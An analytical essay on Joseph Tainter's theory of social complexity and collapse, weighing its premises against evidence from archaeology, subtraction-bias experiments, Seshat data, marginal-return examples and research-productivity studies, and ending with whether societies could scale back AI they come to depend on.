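# Complexity as a way of solving problems, and whether societies can step back from technology they depend on

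## What the thesis says and where it comes from

Organisations and societies often deal with a problem by adding something, such as a rule, a specialist or a machine, which then needs upkeep. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter (2006) illustrates this in *Social complexity and sustainability* with dairy farming in the United States between 1850 and 1910. Farmers extended dairying into the winter, fed their cows better and improved sanitation. Each cow's yearly yield rose by half, but the extra work had to be repeated every season, and output per unit of labour fell by 17.5 per cent.

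Eighteen years earlier, in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter (1988) had based a general theory on additions of this kind. He argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, that after a point each addition tends to bring less benefit than the last, and that a society that keeps adding complexity grows weak enough to collapse. Some readers go further and conclude that a complex society cannot simplify even when its members want to. The two claims need different evidence, and a reader can accept the first while doubting the second.

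Tainter trained in anthropology, the usual route into archaeology in the United States, and took his doctorate at Northwestern University. The Archaeological Institute of America lists him as a professor in the Department of Environment and Society at Utah State University. He wrote a first short paper on collapse for a conference in 1982. In an interview of about 2022, he told Nate Hagens, host of the podcast *The Great Simplification*, that the central idea came to him the next year. He was reading ecologists who used the costs and benefits of different strategies to explain how animals forage, and he saw that the same reasoning might explain why societies lose complexity as well as gain it.

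Before setting out his own theory in the book, Tainter reviewed existing explanations of collapse, including exhausted resources, natural disasters, invaders and class conflict. He found most of them incomplete, often because complex societies regularly survive such troubles, so a theory must also explain why a particular society did not. He then applied his theory to the Western Roman Empire, the Classic Maya of the southern lowlands and the Chacoans, who lived around Chaco Canyon in what is now New Mexico. None of the three left the records needed to calculate the return on complexity, and he says plainly that a quantitative test is impossible. The cases show that the theory fits what historians and archaeologists know, which is weaker support than a measurement would be.

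### What complexity is, and what it costs

Tainter uses *complexity* to mean the number of different parts, roles and rules in a society, and the organisation that holds them together. A hunter-gatherer society has no more than a few dozen distinct social roles, while modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations.

The 2006 paper defines complexity by differentiation, meaning how many unlike parts a society has, and organisation, meaning how far the society constrains what people do. Complexity is easily confused with wealth, advanced technology and especially size, because the 1988 book lists size among the marks of complexity. The 2006 definition is more useful because it leaves size out. A farming people can double in number by founding more villages like the old ones, without adding new roles or rules.

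A society can also become more complex without becoming wealthier. The late Roman government doubled its army, raised taxes and dictated people's occupations without a new source of wealth. Tainter (2011) argues in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability* that people usually take on complexity to solve a problem and then have to find the energy for it. He rejects the common assumption that complexity grows because surplus energy allows it.

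Tainter changed his mind about one of his own examples. American forces landed in North Africa in November 1942 with some 500,000 different kinds of item, and in 1988 he cited that figure to illustrate the complexity of industrial societies. He later told Hagens that the expedition was complicated but not complex, because it had the parts without the organisation. The Americans had loaded the ships haphazardly and had to unload almost everything to find anything. Combat loading, which puts the things troops need first on top, would have supplied the organisation. It follows that nobody can tell whether a machine makes a society more complex without looking at the roles and rules that come with it and those it replaces.

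The *cost of complexity* is the energy, labour, money or time that people spend to create, maintain and replace all this. In *Complexity, problem-solving, sustainability and resilience*, Tainter (2014) calls it a metabolic cost, like the food a body needs just to keep going. The people who bear the cost are often not those who benefit. The 2006 paper gives the example of software companies, which leave the cost of supporting their complex products to users and to technical staff elsewhere. Before fossil fuels, the cost was obvious because a more complex society meant harder work. Fuel now does so much of that work that complexity seems free, as Tainter put it to Hagens.

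### Losing complexity, and going back on purpose

Tainter defines *collapse* as a rapid, substantial loss of an established level of complexity. The loss must take no more than a few decades; anything slower or milder is decline. The society must also have held its level of complexity, or been building towards it, for more than one or two generations, which rules out the short-lived Carolingian Empire. Late in the book he adds that collapse can happen only where no rival is strong enough to move in. The Byzantine and Ottoman empires gradually lost territory to competitors who went on governing it, so he does not count their disintegration as collapse. He does count the Chacoans, whose communities had joined in a regional system for evening out food supplies. When a last drought came, they left the system because the burdens of staying had come to outweigh the benefits. Scholars still use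 this definition; Sabin Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, begins a survey of theories of collapse with it.

*Simplification* is a deliberate reduction of complexity by a society or an institution. Tainter notes that many businesses simplified their management and cut costs in the 25 years before 2006 in order to compete. Simplification differs from collapse because it is deliberate, although he sometimes uses "simplification" for both.

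A *ratchet* is a process where steps forward are easy and steps back are obstructed or much harder. For example, Roman emperors paid their soldiers a bounty when they took the throne, and Tainter writes that the soldiers came to regard it as a right. After that, an emperor gained little by paying the bounty but took a risk if he refused.

*Retreat* means giving up a technology in use, or using much less of it. A household retreats in a small way when it starts growing its own food to rely less on the industrial economy. Retreat need not simplify anything. A bank that replaced its computers with paper ledgers would need more clerks, supervisors and rules for checking their work.

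*Dependence* is a condition in which losing a technology would leave people worse off than if they had never adopted it. Being worse off than before the loss is not enough, because that is true of losing anything useful. Tainter argues that when an administration falls, farmers who can feed themselves may even gain, because they stop paying for it. But much of the population of an industrial country has neither the opportunity nor the ability to produce food, and there he expects collapse to bring an "overwhelming loss of life". Those people would be worse off than subsistence farmers who had never had an industrial food supply.

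### The argument in five premises

The theory, together with the stronger conclusion about simplification, rests on five premises.

1. Societies answer problems by adding complexity. They develop technologies, found institutions, appoint specialists, write regulations and gather information, because such measures usually work and people can put them in place quickly.
2. Complexity costs something. Every added part takes energy, labour, money or time, and the cost per head rises as a society becomes more complex.
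3. The returns diminish. People use the cheap and general solutions first. Beyond some point, one more unit of spending on complexity therefore brings a smaller extra benefit, or *marginal return*, than the unit before it.
4. Additions become hard to reverse. People adapt to an office, a tax or a service and seldom remove it, so the costs accumulate.
5. Without new resources, complexity falls by collapse and not by choice. A society can put this off with an *energy subsidy*, a new supply of energy or resources that pays for complexity it could not otherwise afford. Conquered provinces served Rome in this way, and fossil fuels serve industrial countries now.

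Tainter's own list is shorter, with four ideas that explain collapse in his 1988 book: societies are problem-solving organisations, they need energy, greater complexity costs more per head, and investment in complexity often reaches a point of declining marginal returns. These cover the premises about problems, costs and returns, and he states them at the start of the argument and again in the summary. He holds them firmly, but as tendencies. He says that returns on complexity do not always decline, and that up to a certain point benefits grow faster than costs. His list does not include the claims that additions are hard to reverse or that a society cannot choose to simplify.

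Tainter is more guarded about reversal, writing that "Once developed, complex social features are rarely dropped." He notes that governments raise taxes more often than they cut them, and that standing armies seldom shrink. He also borrows the economist Mancur Olson's description of a spiral in which lobbyists look for loopholes, regulators close them, and the work requires ever more specialists. This is evidence that societies rarely drop complex features, but it does not settle whether they could. A society may keep its offices and taxes because most of its members still want them, in which case they would be free to go back if they changed their minds. To show that societies cannot go back, one would need cases in which people wanted to and could not, or could only by doing themselves severe harm.

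An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* saw the same gap. The reviewer argues that if Tainter's model is right, irreversibility in human organisations is the main thing that makes societies collapse, yet Tainter scatters his remarks on it through the book and never develops them. Tainter does say why a state cannot build up its institutions until they yield as much as possible and then stop: new problems keep arriving, and each calls for a response, typically at a higher cost. This explains why a society has to keep adding, but not why it could not scrap old additions to free resources for new ones. The complaint is fair, because on that point Tainter offers little beyond the loophole spiral and the observation that people come to expect the benefits they already receive.

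Tainter states the claim that complexity falls only by collapse most starkly in *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* (1996), where he writes that in time, problem-solving systems "either require increasing energy subsidies or they collapse". Elsewhere he allows more outcomes. In the 2006 paper he adds simplification as a third, with the Byzantine Empire after the seventh century as his example, and calls the strategy "truly rare" in the history of complex societies. He told Hagens that he had found no other society that survived by simplifying, and that the Byzantines had not planned to simplify but did so after the Arab conquests took about half their revenue. A society may also go on for centuries putting in more and getting less, as Tainter says the Romans and the Maya did, or it may come under a neighbour's rule.

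Tainter makes a separate argument about modern states. Economic and military strength go together, so a country that unilaterally scaled back its economy would invite domination by its rivals. He concludes that there is no rational option of returning to a lower economic level. The obstacle in this case is outside the society, and binding guarantees among the rivals might remove it, although he considers such guarantees unrealistic.

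Collapse can involve some choice. The Chacoan communities that left their network chose to do so, and Tainter thinks their decision was sensible. He describes collapse in general as "a rational, economizing process" that may benefit much of the population. But he rarely finds a society in history that chose to reduce its own complexity and stayed together.

A similar question arises about artificial intelligence (AI). If people come to depend on AI for work they once did themselves, will they still be able to use much less of it later? What would they have to spend in the meantime to keep that option open?

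## Why societies answer problems by adding complexity

The first premise, that societies answer problems by adding complexity, needs explaining because complexity brings extra work and people tend to avoid unnecessary work. Tainter notes that complex societies are recent and rare in some four million years of human ancestry, and he collects reports of people who could have produced much more but preferred leisure. The !Kung of the Kalahari Desert got all the food they needed in two and a half days a week. Kapauku farmers in New Guinea worked about two hours a day in their fields. Among 25 families in the Russian farming community of Volokolamsk, the more workers a household had for its size, the less each of them did.

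Tainter argues that societies add complexity because it usually works and because people can do it quickly by building on what they already have. A government with tax collectors, for instance, can introduce another tax without designing a new administration. The burden also looks manageable, because people weigh each addition against the immediate problem, seldom consider the total, and can leave part of the burden to later generations.

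European warfare shows how such steps follow one another. In the fifteenth century siege guns ended the advantage of stone castles, so builders turned to low, thick walls with angled bastions that could support cannon. In the field, massed archers and pikemen made the armoured knight obsolete, and soldiers with firearms soon replaced both. These soldiers needed drill, and commanders had to learn to combine them with cavalry, cannon and reserves. Several states' armies grew tenfold between 1500 and 1700. Each step answered a real threat, and a ruler who refused it risked defeat.

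Tainter describes each step of this kind as both reasonable and necessary. "Necessary" is the stronger claim, because an addition may work even if removing something, or making a change that took fewer resources, would have worked as well. Evidence that people add complexity when they face problems therefore doesn't show that they had to.

### Energy first or problems first

Tainter rejects the older view that societies grew complex because people had more energy than they needed to survive, which freed some of them to become craftspeople, officials and inventors. He calls this view naive because it assumes that people want complexity and will develop it as soon as they have enough energy. The !Kung and the Kapauku could have produced a surplus but chose not to.

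If people take on complexity because they have spare energy, they can reduce both by consuming less. In his 2011 paper, Tainter rejects that conclusion. He argues that problems are inevitable and that solving them requires more complexity, so conservation alone cannot make a society sustainable.

Energy and complexity may also drive each other. In Tainter's own account of Europe, military competition pushed states to secure the produce of foreign lands and later fossil fuels. Those resources then let the competition grow beyond what Europe could have supported by itself. Someone looking only at the later part of this history would see new energy followed by new complexity, and might conclude that the older view was right.

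A University of Texas thesis, *Relating energy use to economic complexity*, tested Tainter's theory on modern economies by comparing the complexity of 40 countries' economies between 1995 and 2011 with national data on energy production and consumption. It measured complexity using *entropy*, a quantity from information theory, calculated from tables of what each industry buys from the others. If *p* is the share of all purchases that passes between one pair of industries, entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all the pairs. It is low when a few pairs account for most purchases and high when purchases are spread evenly over many pairs.

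This measure reflects how many different parts an economy has and how evenly they trade, but it leaves out the rules and roles that organize them, which Tainter also counts as complexity. It is also hard to tell from this period which came first, because all 40 economies already depended on fossil fuels when it began.

*Energy, entropy and economic structure*, which also uses tables of trade between industries, found that the most organised economies used the most energy, as both views would predict. But as a single economy became more organised over time, it also seemed to use energy more efficiently. That complicates Tainter's claim that complexity compels people to use more resources, although an economy can become more efficient and still use more energy in total. Tainter developed his theory from pre-industrial societies, and King points out in *Relating US and UK energy expenditures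 (net energy), debt, and interest rates* that it still has to be quantified for modern ones.

### How machines gain parts

The growth of complexity is easier to follow in a single machine, where engineers know what each part is for. The economist W. Brian Arthur explains in *Technologies and Improvement* (2008) that when people push a technology to perform better, some part of it reaches a physical limit. Engineers can swap in a better part or add a new system that works around the limit. Arthur calls adding a system *structural deepening*. For example, turbine blades melt at very high temperatures, so engineers add a cooling system.

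His main example is the compressor of a jet engine, which squeezes the incoming air before the fuel burns. Designers raised the pressure by going from two or three compressors to an assembly of many. The assembly had to work in varying conditions, so they added guide vanes to regulate how much air came in. The vanes needed a control system to sense those conditions and adjust their angle. The air was at such high pressure that a sudden surge could blow it backwards through the engine, so designers added valves to bleed it off. The valves needed their own sensors and controls.

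Frank Whittle's 1936 prototype jet engine had a few hundred parts. A modern aircraft engine has more than 22,000 parts and is 40 to 50 times as powerful. If "a few hundred" means about 300, the number of parts has grown roughly seventyfold, somewhat more than the power.

Scientific instruments also become more complex as their builders solve problems. Astronomers can detect a planet by the slight shift it causes in the colour of its star's light. To measure that shift, Geoff Marcy and Paul Butler passed the starlight through iodine vapour, which gave them a fixed pattern for comparison. The temperature of the iodine chamber drifted, so the instrument needed a system to stabilise it. The Earth's motion also distorted the reading, and correcting for it required NASA data and an algorithm. Between 1990 and 2008, the smallest stellar motion that astronomers could measure fell from about 50 metres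 per second to about one.

Solutions create problems of their own, which Tainter's list of reasons leaves out but structural deepening explains. In the jet engine, for example, an improvement to the compressor created the danger of a surge. Arthur lists four reasons for adding a system: to improve performance, to cope with changed conditions, to handle a wider range of tasks, and to make the machine safer or more reliable. All four also apply to each added system, so one addition can lead to several more.

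However, a society's complexity lies in its roles and rules, not in the parts of its machines. Arthur describes a cycle in which an old design accumulates additions and yields less and less, until a new principle replaces it. Engineers can test the new design while the old one stays in service, but a country can seldom test a second government alongside the first.

### Overlooking the option to remove something

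People may also add things because removing something does not occur to them. The behavioural scientist Gabrielle Adams and her colleagues tested this in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (*Nature*, 2021). They gave 1,585 people eight puzzles and problems that allowed adding or removing things, according to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*. In one puzzle, people had to make a pattern on a grid symmetrical by shading or erasing squares. Of 94 participants, 73 (78 per cent) added squares and 18 (19 per cent) removed them. The other three kept the same number of squares and rearranged them.

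A further experiment tested whether people had considered removal and rejected it, or had never thought of it. The researchers offered 197 people on a university campus a dollar to stabilise a Lego roof that rested on a single block at one corner. The simplest solution was to remove the block and let the roof rest on the wide pillar beneath. The researchers told everyone that each added piece would cost ten cents. Of the 98 people who were told only this, 40 (41 per cent) removed the block. The other 99 were also told that removing pieces was free, and 60 of them (61 per cent) removed it. The first group could have worked out that removal was free, so the reminder probably affected whether people thought of removing the block more than it affected their incentives. In other experiments, Adams and colleagues found that people were more likely to notice that they could subtract when they had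 several attempts, and less likely when they had other things to keep in mind.

Later studies give a more mixed picture. FORRT's public atlas of replications records one successful repeat of *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, by Fillon and colleagues in 2022. Their participants came up with 1,155 ideas for adding something and 297 for removing something.

Martinez, Koff and George (2024), in *Individual Differences in Subtractive Thinking and Creative Problem-Solving*, gave versions of three of the tasks to 252 people, who were supervised on video calls. Only 20 per cent proposed removing something from the Lego structure, and 35 per cent had at least one idea for removing something from a miniature golf course. On the grids, however, people removed squares about three-quarters of the time. The researchers suspect that their participants were more attentive because they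 were paid and supervised, which would fit the earlier finding about distraction. Scores on the three tasks hardly correlated, so the tendency to subtract does not look like a fixed trait.

*People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (Juvrud, Myers and Nyström, 2024), a smaller study of 58 adults in Sweden and the United States and 58 Swedish children, found that culture and age matter too. Adults showed no preference for adding on grids with neutral patterns. In the Lego task, a bias towards adding appeared only when the researchers grouped people who only added bricks with those who both added and removed them. Swedish adults subtracted more often than Americans, though not on every pattern, and children of nine and ten added more than adults did on the grids. In a computer game, players who had practised opening doors by either adding or removing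 blocks tended to keep using the method they had practised.

That result suggests that practice can shift the habit either way, but a direct attempt to train people was inconclusive. Neroni (2025), in *Subtract to solve*, divided 59 students in Naples into three groups and gave them all a grid they could solve faster by removing squares. Among the untrained students, 55 per cent chose the longer method of adding squares, compared with 37 per cent of those who had practised on similar grids. With only about 20 students in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

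Together, the experiments show that people often overlook subtraction, especially when a task is open-ended, but that the tendency varies widely with the task and the people. The experiments involve individuals who spend a few minutes on a puzzle, whereas a government has months to consider a reform and can pay people to look for things to cut. It may still avoid cutting, but for a different reason. Hal Arkes, who studies decision-making at Ohio State University, told Science News that leaders who add people and money make friends, while subtraction "has serious downsides".

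If officials add a rule because nobody thought of repealing one, the society could have had less complexity at no loss. That would weaken Tainter's claim that each added step of complexity is necessary. Reminding officials that they can repeal rules might help in such cases, but it will do little if they already see the option and fear the people who would lose by it.

### Complexity from war and from rulers

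The argument so far assumes that complexity solves problems that a society's members share. Theories that assume this are called *functionalist*. They hold that states grew because large populations needed someone to maintain irrigation, store grain or protect trade. *Conflict* theories hold that states grew through war with their neighbours, or because rulers used them to control everyone else. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, centres his account on extraction by elites.

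Tainter knew this objection. According to a reader's comment under *Is an increasing complexity a result of inevitable processes*, in 1988 he granted that conflict theory had some good points but favored the problem-solving explanation. The essay itself doubts whether complexity mainly answers real problems.

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, put the competing theories to a statistical test. They used Seshat, a databank that codes historical and archaeological evidence on past societies as numbers. Their sample had 373 societies from 35 regions, dating from 9600 BC to AD 1900. They measured complexity in three ways:

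- the size of a society, from its population, its territory and its largest settlement;
- the number of levels in its administrative, military and settlement hierarchies;
- the specialisation of its government, from 11 features such as full-time officials, professional judges and a legal code.

*Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* points out that farming, large populations, cities and political hierarchy often appear together. A simple correlation therefore cannot show which causes which, so Turchin and colleagues followed each region century by century. They tested whether a possible cause in one century helped to predict complexity in the next, after allowing for how complex the society already was. They tried every combination of 17 possible causes, more than 100,000 in all, and compared the results using the Akaike information criterion, a score that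 balances how well a model fits the data against how many terms it has.

| Type of cause | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Crop yields; years since farming became common | Both predicted greater complexity |
| Public services and the economy | Infrastructure, irrigation, urbanisation, markets, money, information systems | No reliable effect |
| Scale | Population, territory | No reliable effect |
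| Conflict within a society | Class divisions, levels of hierarchy, reliance on cereal crops | No reliable effect |
| Religion | Belief in moralising supernatural punishment, human sacrifice | No reliable effect |
| Conflict between societies | Range of military technology; iron and cavalry | Both predicted greater complexity, iron and cavalry most strongly |

The best models that combined agriculture with functionalist causes scored 23 to 63 points worse than those that combined it with war. By a common rule, a model that scores more than 10 points worse than the best one has essentially no support.

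For the size of a society, the best model was:

*size next century = −0.24 + 1.2 × size now − 0.04 × (size now)² + 0.10 × crop yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry + a random term*

Size is on a logarithmic scale, so one unit means a tenfold increase. The score for iron and cavalry runs from 0 for a society with neither to 2 for a society with both. Gaining both adds 0.32 to a society's size a century later, roughly doubling it, and some of that gain carries over into the following centuries. The negative squared term slows growth as societies get larger, so size eventually levels off at a new, higher level. History roughly fits this pattern. Empires of about three million square kilometres arose three or four centuries after cavalry arrived, and the largest ones then stayed near that size for almost two thousand years, until gunpowder.

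Better weapons might be a result of complex states rather than a cause of them. Turchin and colleagues answer that stateless people on the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas invented mounted warfare, which then spread to the empires. In a separate analysis, they found that a society's own complexity did not predict its military technology.

Crops were the main energy supply of most of these societies, so the results on agriculture bear on the dispute about energy. Higher yields came before greater complexity, which favours the older view. But the first large state usually appeared about two thousand years after the adoption of farming, and 23 per cent of the regions that were farming by 500 BC had produced no large state by 1500. A food supply made complexity possible but was not enough to cause it. The researchers also found a weaker effect in the other direction, from specialised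 government to higher yields, as one would expect from Tainter's account.

They describe their conclusions about causes as provisional. They could not separate the effect of iron from that of cavalry, and a cause they did not measure might explain both. Few independent checks exist because most quantitative work on this question uses the same data. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which relied on Seshat.

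The test is also weaker evidence against the problem-solving explanation than the scores suggest. Most of the functionalist measures record solutions, such as roads and grain stores, rather than the problems that led to them. If a drought led a kingdom to appoint its first grain officials, the data would show the officials but not the drought. Even if the drought were recorded, steps of a century would be too coarse to show which came first. One of the three measures of complexity is size, which Tainter's later definition leaves out, but war and crop yields also predicted the other two, which are closer to his meaning.

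There was also little support for the idea that complexity grew as a tool of the ruling class. None of the three measures of conflict within a society had a reliable effect on the growth of complexity. Rulers may still have taken most of the benefit once it had grown.

### Whether war counts as a problem

A defender of Tainter can reply that war is a problem too, and that a whole population may share it. Tainter treats it that way when he discusses European armies and explains why Roman emperors enlarged theirs. Turchin and colleagues come close to agreeing, since they use military technology to measure how much people invest together in defence when their neighbours threaten them. On this reading, their study supports the premise and shows which problem mattered most.

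The reply works well for defence but less well for conquest. Soon after Western weapons reached Hawaii, Kamehameha I, who ruled one of several chiefdoms, used them to bring the whole archipelago into his kingdom. The larger state solved no problem for the chiefs he defeated. The two situations look the same in the Seshat data, which follow whichever society held a region in each century. If an empire conquers a region of villages, complexity there rises sharply, even though the villagers added nothing.

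War can also produce complexity without anyone choosing it as a solution. Turchin and colleagues favour a theory in which competition between societies eliminates the badly organised ones. The survivors would tend to be complex whatever their reasons for changing their institutions. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* finds that complexity has increased more often than it has decreased, but also that many societies shrank because they failed to develop the institutions they needed. These findings fit both a history in which people solved their problems by adding complexity and one in which many societies failed and their neighbours absorbed them.

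The claim that societies add complexity to solve problems cannot be wrong if a "problem" is anything people want. Conquest would then count as solving a shortage of land, and building a palace as solving a lack of prestige. To make the claim testable, a historian would have to identify the problem from evidence other than the added complexity, show that the problem came first, and show that people added the complexity to deal with it. The claim would then fail wherever complexity grew after a good harvest or a discovery of coal without any new problem, or wherever people under threat regularly coped by cutting back. The jet engine passes this test, as do fortresses redesigned to withstand siege guns. Most early states left too few records for historians to apply the test.

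There is better evidence for a narrower version of the premise, that societies with productive farming tended to become more complex when they faced armed rivals. If societies add complexity to match rivals, stepping back is harder. A kingdom can dismiss the officials it appointed to manage a water shortage when the rains return, but if it enlarged its army and tax offices to match a neighbour, it cannot safely scale back alone. Tainter described modern states as being in this position.

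## Diminishing returns to complexity

Matching its rivals costs a state money. Tainter reports that the cost of fielding a European soldier rose by 500 per cent in the decades before 1630, and that Spain's debts grew by 3,000 per cent in the century after 1556. James IV of Scotland ordered a great warship in 1511 that cost him almost half a year's income. Prices in general were also rising, so complexity explains only part of the increase.

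Greater complexity may not always raise the cost per head, though the second premise says it must, because an addition can save more than it uses. Tainter's *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies* cites Gregory Johnson's finding that the work of communicating grows faster than the size of a group. Twenty people who all deal directly with one another have 190 links to keep up. If one of them relays everyone's messages, 19 links are enough. Coordinating takes up that person's time, yet the group may spend less time on communication than before. Whether added complexity is worthwhile therefore depends on the benefits of each addition as well as the resources it uses.

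### When a falling return becomes a loss

Popular accounts of diminishing returns often run together three conditions:

- The marginal return is falling, but each addition may still bring in more than it costs.
- The marginal return is below the marginal cost. The latest addition loses money, although complexity as a whole may still pay.
- The total benefit is below the total cost, so the society would be better off without any of it.

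Suppose *C* is a society's level of complexity, each unit costs 1, and the total benefit is 20√*C*. The marginal return is then 10/√*C*, which falls from the start.

| Complexity (*C*) | Total benefit | Total cost | Net gain | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 225 | 300 | 225 | 75 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 625 | 500 | 625 | −125 | 0.40 |

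The best level is *C* = 100, where the benefit of one more unit equals its cost. Between 100 and 400, each added unit costs more than it brings in, but the society is still better off than it would be with no complexity. At 400, the net gain falls to zero.

Tainter writes that a society becomes "increasingly vulnerable to collapse" once its marginal return begins to decline. But a falling marginal return does not by itself make a society weaker. In the example, the net gain keeps growing until *C* = 100 even though the marginal return falls the whole time.

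Tainter's reasons for expecting collapse fit the range between 100 and 400 better. He argues that a society needs reserves to survive rare, severe shocks such as an invasion or a change of climate, and that heavy spending on complexity uses them up. If the net gain serves as the reserve, a society at *C* = 100 can absorb a shock of 50, but at *C* = 324 it has only 36 to spare. He adds that local communities then see less reason to stay, because they pay higher taxes while roads and irrigation systems decay.

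He also points out that societies usually take on these costs just to keep what they have, which makes the return hard to measure. Someone who compares a kingdom before and after it enlarges its army may see higher taxes and no improvement in people's lives. But if the army prevented an invasion, the comparison misses the damage it avoided.

### What an energy subsidy changes

Suppose a new source of energy halves the cost of each unit of complexity. The best level of complexity rises from 100 to 400, where the benefit is 400, the cost is 200 and the net gain is 200. The society becomes four times as complex and doubles its net gain.

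If the subsidy ends, the cost returns to 400 and the net gain falls to zero. The society is worse off than if it had never found the new energy and had stayed at *C* = 100, so it has become dependent on the subsidy. It could recover by cutting its complexity by three-quarters, if it could do so at low cost and in time.

Fossil fuels are a very large energy subsidy. *The Nexus of Population, Energy, Innovation, and Complexity* (Taylor and Tainter, 2016) puts a person's daily food needs at 2,000 to 2,500 kilocalories. Daily energy use per person in the United States peaked in the mid-1970s at about a hundred times that amount. Even food now depends on fossil fuels, since industrial countries use about ten calories of them to produce one calorie of food.

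An energy subsidy can also shrink gradually, because producing energy takes energy and people use the best deposits first. When one unit of energy invested yields 50, producers need 2 per cent of their output to keep producing. At a yield of 10 they need 10 per cent, and at a yield of 2 they need half. The rest of society would barely notice the fall from 50 to 10, but the fall from 10 to 2 would take away almost half of its supply.

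### Tainter's curve

On Tainter's own curve, total benefit climbs steeply, levels off and then declines, whereas in the example it rises ever more slowly but never falls. Beyond the peak the marginal return is negative, so each increase in complexity reduces the total benefit. Tainter marks two levels of complexity, C1 before the peak and C3 after it, that bring the same benefit. A society at C3 could in principle return to C1 and keep that benefit while using fewer resources.

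Tainter says that costs exceed benefits at point C3 on his curve, but the curve's shape does not show this because benefit and cost are on separate axes with no common unit. Total benefit falls only if added complexity does damage as well as raising costs, as when late Roman taxes led peasants to abandon their land.

### The evidence from farms, schools, patents and medicine

Tainter supports the idea of diminishing returns with figures from several fields. When reading them, it helps to distinguish the marginal return from the *average return*, which is total benefit divided by total cost. For example, he reports that farm labour in northern Greece was about 15 times as productive at 200 hours per hectare a year as at 2,000 hours, and that the farmer who worked longer still harvested more. If these were average returns, 2,000 hours would produce only about two-thirds as much as 200 hours.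 For both statements to be true, the comparison must be of marginal returns, meaning the output from the last hours worked.

The education figures come closer to measuring a marginal return. In 1924 S. G. Strumilin found that each of the first two years of schooling raised a Soviet worker's skills by an average of 14.5 per cent. The third year added 8 per cent, and the fourth to sixth years added 4 to 5 per cent each. The return diminishes, but the later years may still have been worthwhile. If pay rose in line with skill and a year at school cost a full year's wage, a year that raised skills by 4.5 per cent would pay for itself after about 22 years of work.

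Tainter also uses Fritz Machlup's figures for the United States in the late 1950s, when a year of college cost nearly eleven times as much per person as a year of a small child's education at home. This comparison shows that specialised education is expensive but doesn't measure its benefits. Tainter adds that from 1900 to 1960, education produced steadily less specialised expertise for the money spent on it. This trend concerns the supply of experts rather than what they achieved.

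Tainter's figures on patents cover only 1942 to 1958, when American patent applications fell relative to the resources put into research. He acknowledges that patents are a controversial measure. Such a short series can also mislead, as a longer one shows. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) describes the physicist Jonathan Huebner's count of American patents per person, which peaked in 1915, fell to half that level by 1985 and was back to three-quarters of it by 1999.

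Tainter considers medicine a better test because he thinks its return is easy to determine. His index, American life expectancy divided by the percentage of gross national product (GNP) spent on health, fell by nearly 60 per cent between 1930 and 1982. He attributes the fall to medicine having first overcome the diseases that were cheap to tackle. Penicillin, for example, came out of basic research with a total bill of $20,000 at most.

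However, the index was almost bound to fall. Life expectancy rose over the period, so a fall of this size means the share of GNP spent on health more than doubled. To keep the index steady, life expectancy would have had to grow by the same proportion, for example from 60 years to well over 120.

The index can also fall when the marginal return stays constant. If people would live for 40 years without any health care, and each percentage point of GNP spent on it added five years, they would live to 60 at 4 per cent of GNP, and the index would be 15. At 8 per cent they would live to 80 and the index would be 10, even though each extra point still added five years.

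A fairer test would divide the extra years of life by the extra spending, leave out gains from clean water and better food, and count relief from pain and disability as benefits. Returns in medicine may well diminish, but this index cannot establish that they do.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Research matters more to the argument than the other examples because an invention can raise the return on everything else. In a lecture, Tainter quotes economists who wrote in 1963 that an innovative society need not accept diminishing returns. If research yields less and less, innovation can offset diminishing returns only for a time.

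*Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter, 2010) used American patent records to study the productivity of innovation. Taylor and Tainter cite it to support their view that innovation grows more complex and costly while its returns decline. Gilbert's *The End of Invention?* describes work by Tainter and colleagues on three million patents from the United States and abroad. In the mid-1970s, single inventors and small groups commonly applied for patents. Since then, teams have become much larger and the number of patents per inventor has dropped sharply.

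One possible reason is that there is more to learn. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2005) argues that as knowledge accumulates, innovators must study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and specialists have to work in teams.

Patents per inventor is still a crude measure. If a patent that once took two inventors now takes three, the measure falls by a third, even if the new patent is worth ten times as much. Tainter told his audience that innovation was becoming "either unproductive or unaffordable". Patent counts cannot show this, because they don't compare the value of inventions with their cost.

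Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, used a different measure. They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity:

*growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity*

If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less to growth on average. Chip makers came to need more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of computer chips as they had in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues also found sharp declines in research productivity in other industries, products and firms. For the economy as a whole, they estimate that it falls by about half every 13 years, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy reviews their evidence alongside other studies and concludes that innovation does mostly get harder.

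The result depends on counting growth in percentages. Each doubling of chip density counts as the same amount of progress, although it adds twice as many transistors as the one before. Over 20 doublings, the last adds about half a million times as many transistors as the first, so the return per researcher, measured in transistors, rose enormously. Percentages are the better measure if people value each doubling about equally, but that is an assumption.

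*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports other objections. Some critics think ideas are becoming cheaper to produce, some think the measurements are flawed, and others think new technologies have become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient. There are also at least five measures of research productivity, and they do not rise and fall together.

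Even if Bloom and colleagues are right, progress need not stop. Gwern points out in *Long Stagnation* that the total number of patents can keep rising if spending or the number of researchers rises. The evidence from Bloom and colleagues supports a limited version of the premise, that each further percentage gain takes more research than the one before. Research could still pay for itself many times over.

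### What AI has changed so far

All these studies measure effort mainly in human researchers. AI can now do part of their work, and the most striking results so far are in mathematics and computing.

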